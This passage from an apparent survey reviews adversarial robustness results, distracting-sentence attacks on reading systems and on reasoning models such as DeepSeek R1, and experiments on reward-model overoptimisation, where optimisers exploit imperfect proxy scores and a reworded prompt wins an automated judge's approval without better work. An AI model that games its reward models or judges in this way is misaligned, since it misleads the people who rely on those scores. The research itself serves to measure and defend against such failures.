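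| Images and threat model | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number by up to 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| Same | Adversarial training as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Same | First in the ranking, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance up to 0.5 | Highest under AutoAttack | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, each number by up to 8/255 | First in the ranking | 75.22% | 42.66% |
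| ImageNet, each number by up to 4/255 | Highest under AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-100 row, for a version of the task with a hundred classes, comes from a separate RobustBench table. The figures under AutoAttack alone come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which also notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

The leading CIFAR-10 network is very large and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, but an adversary can still find a small change that fools it on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Networks have nevertheless become more robust since 2018, and the older results have held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the 2018 method, and later attacks have lowered that figure by only about three points.

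The two figures marked as AutoAttack results are less reliable. Both belong to networks with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in their internal signals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the add-on reduced this to 73.10%, below the original. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered the figure from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet figure may well be too high for the same reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network as first on ImageNet.

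On only four of the 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking does the strongest known attack reduce accuracy by over half a percentage point more than AutoAttack does. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for conventional adversarial training, though researchers may not have tried as hard to defeat the other 94 networks. The designers of one network proved that no allowed change can fool it on 32.24% of the test images. It remains correct on 32.64% under attack, so the attacks missed at most 0.4% of the test images.

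*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes another add-on, which raised the accuracy of a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy. Given what happened to MeanSparse, this gain is provisional until outsiders have tested the add-on with attacks designed against it.

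Robust networks are usually still less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones. Among those with a published figure for exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The table above shows a loss of 1.1 points for the leading CIFAR-10 network, which is an understatement because the undefended network there is much smaller and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Systems that combine a robust network with an ordinary one lose less, and one of them has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

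### Distracting sentences in reading tests

Text is harder to attack by gradient than images because words do not change by small amounts, and replacing a single word can change the correct answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems that answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They avoided this problem by adding a sentence to each passage and leaving the rest unchanged.

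A program wrote the extra sentence by changing key words in the question, making up an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. In one example, the question was which quarterback had been 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. This did not contradict the passage, but it changed one system's answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

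Across sixteen published systems, the average score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell less, from about 93% to about 80%. When the added text could be any string of words, grammatical or not, the average for four systems fell to 7%. The systems had evidently relied on finding a sentence that shared many words with the question. This usually works in ordinary passages because few of them contain a sentence that closely matches the question but is about something else.

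Jia and Liang also trained one system on passages that ended with an added sentence containing a false answer, and its score on the attack rose from about 35% to 70%. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and drew the false answers from a new list, the score dropped to about 39%, because the system had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

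Much more capable language models have shown a similar weakness. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for irrelevant sentences that cause errors when added to mathematics problems. They then tried those sentences on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that works through problems step by step. The chance of a wrong answer more than doubled when a problem included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Errors were still uncommon, and both models date from around the beginning of 2025, so newer ones may react differently.

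### Measuring robustness in minutes

Jia and Liang's method works only where a program can check fairly reliably that the correct answer has stayed the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a task where only people could judge this. Its classifier had to reject story continuations, written by a language model, in which somebody got hurt. No formula defines an injury in a story, and there is no natural measure of the distance between two stories, so the researchers measured robustness as the time a paid tester needed to find an injury that the classifier missed.

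In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had testers write or alter stories to make a classifier fail, then added the successful stories to the training data. Some testers had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Adversarial training raised the average time to find a failure from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it, while performance on ordinary stories stayed about the same.

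The time needed to find a failure is a useful measure because it directly reflects the adversary's effort and works for any kind of input. Here it also shows that the classifier was far from reliable. At 44 minutes per failure, one person without the tool would find about eleven in an eight-hour day. The time also depends on the testers' methods. It fell to 26 minutes with the tool, and a better tool might cut it to seconds. In a later assessment, the Redwood researchers wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

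### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, and a spammer can compose a new picture without caring whether it resembles an existing one. Neither has a reason to keep each pixel value within 8/255 of the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues from such cases that researchers who study a set of attack rules for the sake of security should describe at least one realistic situation that fits those rules. According to the paper, they should give at least an honest rough outline, but they don't need complete knowledge of the system under attack.

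Defenders of the usual threat model reply that it is a minimal test, because a classifier that fails when an adversary may make only tiny changes will also fail when the adversary may make those changes and others. Tiny changes are also more practical to test, since nobody needs to check whether the correct answer has changed. Larger changes can alter it. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence whose developers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an adversary had replaced up to 55 pixels, although replacing 25 can be enough to change which digit people see.

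The reply is right about adversaries who can submit any digital file. It is weaker for someone with a sticker or a can of paint, who can drastically alter part of a scene but cannot adjust every pixel by a chosen amount. A classifier's result on the minimal test does not settle whether this person could fool it. Many attackers also cannot read the model's weights, although Athalye and colleagues think a credible threat model should at least let the adversary know the model's design and training method and send it queries.

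A test needs a realistic attacker only if it is used to support a claim about security. Researchers can also use tiny changes to inputs to find out what a classifier has learned, as in the experiment where networks learned to recognise ordinary photographs from training images with seemingly wrong labels. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone would carry out the attack. But a company that wants to know whether its spam filter will stop spammers needs a test in which the testers may send anything a spammer could send.

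## Comparisons across models: ordinary accuracy, natural shift and attack

An easier test that predicted how a classifier will do under attack, or on next year's photographs, would save a lot of work. Several research groups have looked for such predictors by running many existing classifiers through several tests. In these studies each data point is a whole classifier, the proxy is its result on one test, and the target is its result on another. Ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under natural distribution shift extremely well. It predicts almost nothing about performance under attack, and resistance to attack predicts little about performance under natural shift.

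### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Seventy-eight of the classifiers had ordinary training, and most of the others had extra training data or a technique meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training. The natural shifts used unaltered photographs from test sets such as ImageNetV2, which was made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The synthetic shifts included noise, blur, artificial fog and PGD attacks.

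A more accurate classifier usually does better on the shifted test too, even if nobody has made it more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a baseline β to the ordinary classifiers, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a classifier f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one.

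Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 85% accuracy typically get 75% on a new test set, and those with 76% typically get 64%. A classifier that gets 85% and 75% then has an effective robustness of zero. One that gets 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of two points, although it makes more mistakes on both tests. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a technique is applied to a given classifier. If special training turned the first classifier into the second, its relative robustness is minus nine points, so the training was not worth doing.

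Effective robustness under synthetic changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among classifiers not trained in the ordinary way, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks. This was partly because even the best classifiers beat the ImageNetV2 baseline by only about two points, which left little to predict. Those classifiers had trained on far more data than usual, but extra data did not reliably help, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the baseline.

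### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined the baseline using more than 3,000 trained models. They converted each model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on a shifted test with the probit function Φ⁻¹, then plotted one against the other. The function turns an accuracy into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On these axes, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

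The table gives R², the square of the correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
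| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line.

Being on the line does not mean that accuracy stays the same. For ImageNetV2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, obtained

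Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = 0.946 × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) − 0.309,

which turns 85% into 75% and 76% into 64%, the figures in the example above. The correlation therefore survives a shift that costs classifiers at these two levels ten and twelve points.

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy very poorly on images of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on these images. The correlation was also weak for CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added independently to each pixel value (R² = 0.44).

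Miller and colleagues needed correct labels for the shifted images to test whether accuracy on them followed a line when plotted against ordinary accuracy. Baek and colleagues found a check that needs no labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on ordinary and on shifted images. Agreement followed a line in the same cases as accuracy, and the two lines were nearly the same. Neither followed a line on the tissue images, where R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. When accuracy did follow a line, they could use agreement to estimate accuracy on shifted images to within about two percentage points on average.

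Checking whether two networks agree could badly mislead a tester when the inputs are adversarial. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so both networks may agree on a wrong answer, such as calling an altered image of a panda a gibbon.

### Why natural shift can leave the line intact and an adversary cannot be trusted to

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. There are two classes, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every one of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the standard deviation by γ. It also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction, opposite for the two classes. For a classifier with a flat boundary, the new accuracy then satisfies

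Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/(γσ)) × t,

where t is the cosine of the angle between the direction of the move and the direction in which the classifier's score rises. The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so t is only about 1/√d in size and the second term almost vanishes.

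An adversary who has seen the classifier can pick the direction that makes t equal to −1. With 10,000 dimensions, α = γ = 1 and β = 3σ, a random shift typically leaves the accuracy of a 97.7%-accurate classifier between 97.6% and 97.9%, while a chosen shift of the same length lowers it to 16%. The line therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to the models under test, a condition that natural distribution shift meets and an attack does not.

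Results from real attacks are consistent with this. In the robustness ranking above, the undefended CIFAR-10 network has higher ordinary accuracy than the adversarially trained network from 2018, but its accuracy under attack is zero, and more ordinary accuracy would not have raised it.

The model also partly explains the weak result with noise. It predicts a line when the shift changes the scale of the data's variation but not its shape, and independent noise changes the shape. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

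### Accuracy on the wrong line

Under some conditions the line slopes downwards, so the model with the best ordinary accuracy is one of the worst on the shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels with a misleading feature. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the correct answer, with label noise added at a probability of 0.5. They then tested the networks on images without the regional clue.

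Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, ordinary accuracy was negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Without label noise, the correlation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that trained on the noisy labels but stopped before memorising them all. A similar experiment with coloured digits gave a positive correlation at low noise levels and a negative one at high levels.

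To memorise a wrongly labelled image, a network has to find something that distinguishes it from correctly labelled ones. It therefore gives weight to *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the task. On ordinary test images, these features vary in all directions, so their effects mostly cancel. A shift that moves many of them together can make those effects add up.

Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to k nuisance features, and the shift moves each one against the correct answer by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier will then misclassify an input it had got right by a margin of 20 about 16% of the time if k is 100, and 84% if k is 400. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind. In their simulations, a larger training set with the same rate of label noise raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because it contained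 more wrong labels to memorise.

A label-noise probability of 0.5 is high, so the satellite result shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. When labels are noisy, ordinary accuracy can also be a poor guide to other kinds of reliability. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared training methods designed for noisy labels and found that several with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how well they recognised inputs from outside the known classes.

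### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, but it may not help with natural shift, because a pattern can be hard for an attacker to alter and still be misleading. For example, the sea behind a bird fills much of the picture, so tiny changes will not hide it, but the bird may not be a gull. Such a feature is *spurious*, meaning that it correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. *Core* features, such as the shape of the bill, do determine the class.

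Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a linear predictor to show why adversarial training can increase the weight on spurious features. An adversary that may change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can move the prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. Suppose one core feature and three spurious ones carry the same information in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives a length of 1. A weight of ¼ on each of the four features gives the same predictions with a length of ½, which halves how far the adversary can move the prediction, because it now has to spread its change over four features.

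When the limit applies to each feature separately, the adversary can move the prediction by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight across features doesn't reduce the damage. A model can reduce it by using a spurious feature that varies more than the core one. If the spurious feature varies three times as much, a weight of ⅓ is enough, and the damage falls by two thirds.

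Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same two designs. One test measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from random classes instead of their own class. Ten of the networks had been trained against attacks that limited the total change to an image, and nine of these lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. The other ten had been trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel value, and five of these lost more. One network in the first group had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. A test with land birds and water birds on mismatched backgrounds gave similar results, with larger gaps than in ordinary networks for all ten networks in the first group and six in the second.

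They also found that adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, where people photographed objects in their own homes, but about the usual fraction on corrupted images, whose backgrounds still match the objects. This is weaker evidence than the background tests because adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, and even among normally trained networks, less accurate ones can keep a smaller fraction. On the ImageNetV2 line, a network with 85% accuracy keeps 88% of it, while one with 60% accuracy keeps 79%.

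The harm occurs only when the shift breaks the spurious correlation. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour was a clue to the class. When the test images were tinted the same way, the clue raised accuracy under attack. A spurious feature can therefore protect a classifier from small alterations but mislead it on data where the correlation no longer holds.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the trade-off disappears. They trained a linear classifier, used it to alter the training data, trained a second classifier on the result, and tested it on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the class. Altering the data made the second classifier worse if the spurious feature was nearly always right in training and easier to read than the core feature. When the change to each number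 was limited, the alterations could instead improve the classifier if the spurious correlation was only moderate or the core feature was easier to read. They tested this only on synthetic data with two features. Nobody has a good way to measure how easy a feature is to read in real photographs, so researchers cannot yet use the theory to predict which case a given data set falls into.

### Test images selected against a model

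Some test sets lie between natural shift and attack. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, but its makers kept only those that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Swag, a test of common sense in language, was filtered in a similar way. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

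Filtering against one model thus finds many mistakes specific to that model, which a better model doesn't make. Switching to a better model therefore gives some protection when the adversary cannot adapt, for instance because it made its inputs for an older system and no longer makes new ones. An adversary who can repeat the selection against the new model finds new inputs on which that model fails.

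In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-A and other selected images to audit 22 vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The models included several versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and six "robust" versions that other researchers had trained further on adversarial examples. The robust versions were about as accurate as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs but did worse on ImageNet-A (34.17%) and on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached (31.6%). SigLIP2, a newer family with a different training method and data, did best overall.

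Jia and colleagues call these test images natural adversarial examples, but people or programs selected all of them for their ability to mislead models. Someone stuck on the labels, and for a third set, a search procedure tuned an image generator's instructions until more than 84% of the pictures caused errors. The audit is therefore better evidence about attacks than about natural shift. It suggests that resistance to tiny pixel changes does not carry over to stickers, and may make models more vulnerable to them. However, the audit included few CLIP models, and differences in their size or design could explain part of the gap.

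### What a comparison across models can establish

Accuracy on the line is itself an observed correlation. Its reference distribution is the set of models that people happened to build, nearly all of them for high ordinary accuracy. Someone with another aim can easily build a model that falls off the line. Miller and colleagues' example is a model that ignores its input part of the time and answers at random. Baek and colleagues' line predicts 83.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 for a network with 95% ordinary accuracy. If that network guesses on half of all images, its ordinary accuracy falls to 52.5% and its CIFAR-10.2 accuracy to 46.8%. The line predicts only 40.6% at that level of ordinary accuracy, so guessing raises the network's effective robustness by about six points. A developer rewarded for effective robustness alone could gain those points with this worthless change, so relative robustness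 needs to be reported too.

A correlation may also change direction outside the range where most models lie. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how accuracy relates to the detection of inputs from outside the training distribution in 56 networks. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection got worse as accuracy rose, but a single correlation over all the networks did not show this reversal.

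A large number of models can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Testing a thousand CIFAR-10 models establishes the line for CIFAR-10.2 beyond reasonable doubt, but it provides only one observation about whether the next shift will also have a line. The other observations come from the few dozen shifts that researchers have tried, and the tissue images show that a new hospital may be an exception.

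A correlation across models also does not show what would make a model better. Classifiers that did well on brightened or blurred images tended to have higher effective robustness on new data sets, yet Taori and colleagues found that training on such images did not produce substantial effective robustness. Experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger evidence about causes. Sanyal and colleagues did this with label noise, and Moayeri and colleagues did it with adversarial training.

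### One property or several

If robustness were a single property, improving it against attacks would improve it at least a little elsewhere, as sometimes happens. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained network in Taori and colleagues' comparison beat the baseline by 22.7 points and had a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

The results on video are more typical. A classifier had to correctly label the worst of about twenty nearly identical neighbouring frames, which resembles an attack with a very small search budget. Adversarially trained networks beat the baseline by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were less accurate on these videos than the ordinary version, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, because they had lost so much ordinary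 accuracy.

Together with the background tests, this makes it much more plausible that robustness consists of several properties, which overlap when the changes are alike. Resistance to small alterations helps when new images differ from the old ones in that way, but it can do harm when the background changes. Natural shift also includes different conditions, since ordinary accuracy predicts the result for a new collection of photographs but not for a new hospital. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans therefore needs to test it on its own scans, whatever the program's robust accuracy. If anyone might profit from altering those scans, the hospital also needs to test the program with an adaptive attack.

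## Experiments in which an optimiser pursues an imperfect score

An optimiser breaks the correlation between score and quality only if exploiting exceptions to that correlation is an easier way to get a high score than improving quality. To find out when that happens, experimenters need a task on which they can measure both score and quality, while the optimiser receives only the score.

### A large model in place of people

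Developers of language models often optimise them against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. Measuring when its predictions stop being useful would require people to judge many answers at every stage of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a larger reward model in place of the human judges.

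1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, and called it the gold model. Its score was the target.
2. A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. The score of such a model was the proxy.
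4. They optimised answers for the proxy score and recorded what happened to the gold score.

For the last step they used best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. With each method, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge". From a hundred answers, it chose one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34.

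### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original language model. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, as given earlier. With 100 candidates this is about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so d is 1.9. With 60,000 candidates the divergence is only 10 nats.

If R is the average gold score, counted from its starting level, the results followed

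R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at a hundred candidates, the gain would disappear only at about five million. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out.

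The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. The second cannot be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite. The first, however, was chosen when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The regressional effect alone could not have produced the decline, because with independent, normally distributed noise the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers, among which longer ones tend to be better, may keep rewarding length even when more of it no longer helps.

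The divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n selection, both to reach the peak gold score and to pass it. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding the usual KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

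### Larger proxies and more data

A larger proxy gave a higher peak and a slower decline. With the data held constant, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β fell as the proxy grew, so the larger size mainly reduced the later decline.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

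A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not automatically exploit a proxy faster, but it comes from two sizes of a model family that is now several generations old.

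### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement. When the proxy in the riddle example could choose from 30,000 answers, it picked a sentence about potholes that let water damage the road. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would disagree, so the experiment probably recorded some of the gold model's errors as improvements. Real labellers also make mistakes that an optimiser can exploit, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. The design excludes these mistakes by definition.

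The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, and may have made some of the same scoring mistakes. If so, the gold score would not reflect some errors that people would notice, and the true decline would begin earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in extending the curves to models that could.

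### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The target was again another model's rating, here how often GPT-4 preferred the answers.

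Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates.

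This peak grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a linear fit in ln M and 57.1% for one in M. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but both logarithmic fits imply sharply diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) increases by only 40%. The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

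Aouad and colleagues also offer an explanation for the early part of Gao's curves. If the target follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the target's average by more than σ × √(2K). Best-of-100 selection has a divergence of 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and a perfect proxy would achieve 2.51. The initial rise with the square root of the divergence is therefore close to the best any method could do.

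Their theory does not explain the decline. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the target given the comparisons, so optimising it further can never lower the expected target. This is not true of a trained reward model. The experiments also used no human labels, and the researchers simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers rather than training the language model.

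### Traffic, lockdowns, insulin and chat

Laidlaw and colleagues used one chat task in which the true reward is a second reward model, and other tasks in which it is something else. In each task, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward on cases that a base policy produced.

- *Traffic*: a program steers some of the cars joining a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is higher when journeys are shorter. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
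- *Pandemic*: a program sets the level of lockdown in a simulated outbreak of COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
- *Glucose*: a program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
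- *Chat*: a language model answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model built on a network of 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies the "true" reward.

They then trained one policy on the proxy alone, and others on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Nobody can calculate the χ² divergence directly in a complex simulation, so they trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell apart cases produced by the two policies. They used its confidence to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches a given case than the base policy does, and computed the χ² penalty from that estimate.

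The table shows the median true reward across five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and the penalty columns use the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on decisions | χ² penalty on cases reached | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
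| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all four tasks, even though the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Adding the χ² penalty prevented this in every task, but the improvement over the base policy varied. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it achieved 84% and 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. The penalty can keep a policy near familiar behaviour, but it does not add the political cost that the pandemic proxy omits. For chat, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the true reward, which was itself a model, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

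The χ² penalty also made the chat results more consistent. A separate language model rated the new answers above those of the base policy between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty the median was similar, but in one run the figure fell to 12%.

These figures are favourable because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. In the glucose task, a χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −93.3, and one five times as strong gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy. The theory provides a formula for the strength, but it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a developer can estimate only by measuring the true reward on some ordinary cases.

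### Training against the worst target

Liu and colleagues' max-min method finds the worst true reward for the current policy among all those that have a given correlation r with the proxy, then improves the policy against that reward. In effect, training maximises the bound on the target derived earlier from r, the average proxy and χ².

On the same four tasks and a small grid world, the max-min policies did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since the method trains for the worst case. In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random true rewards for each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks, building them from features such as commuting time and the number of infections. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min policies had the highest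 average reward and the least variation, though the differences between methods shrank as the correlation fell.

Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. It did best when that assumption was true, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from training.

Part of the improvement came from training the discriminator for longer. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained it too briefly, so their policies still reached some cases that the base policy never produced. Longer training made this much rarer. The bound gives no protection in these cases, and Liu and colleagues exclude them from the worst-case averages and report their frequency separately. They found none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but suspect the discriminator may have missed some.

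The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues trained with several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. They chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. These values are settings of the algorithm and do not show how strongly proxy and target are correlated.

### Changing the weights, the selection or the prompt

A developer can try to raise a language model's score by retraining it, selecting among its answers, or rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. In a case from Wahi's earlier work, a single change to the prompt's wording raised the share of a system's explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but its precision in identifying defects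 had not changed.

Wahi works through an example with only five possible answers and two faulty proxies.

| Answer | Share of ordinary answers | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
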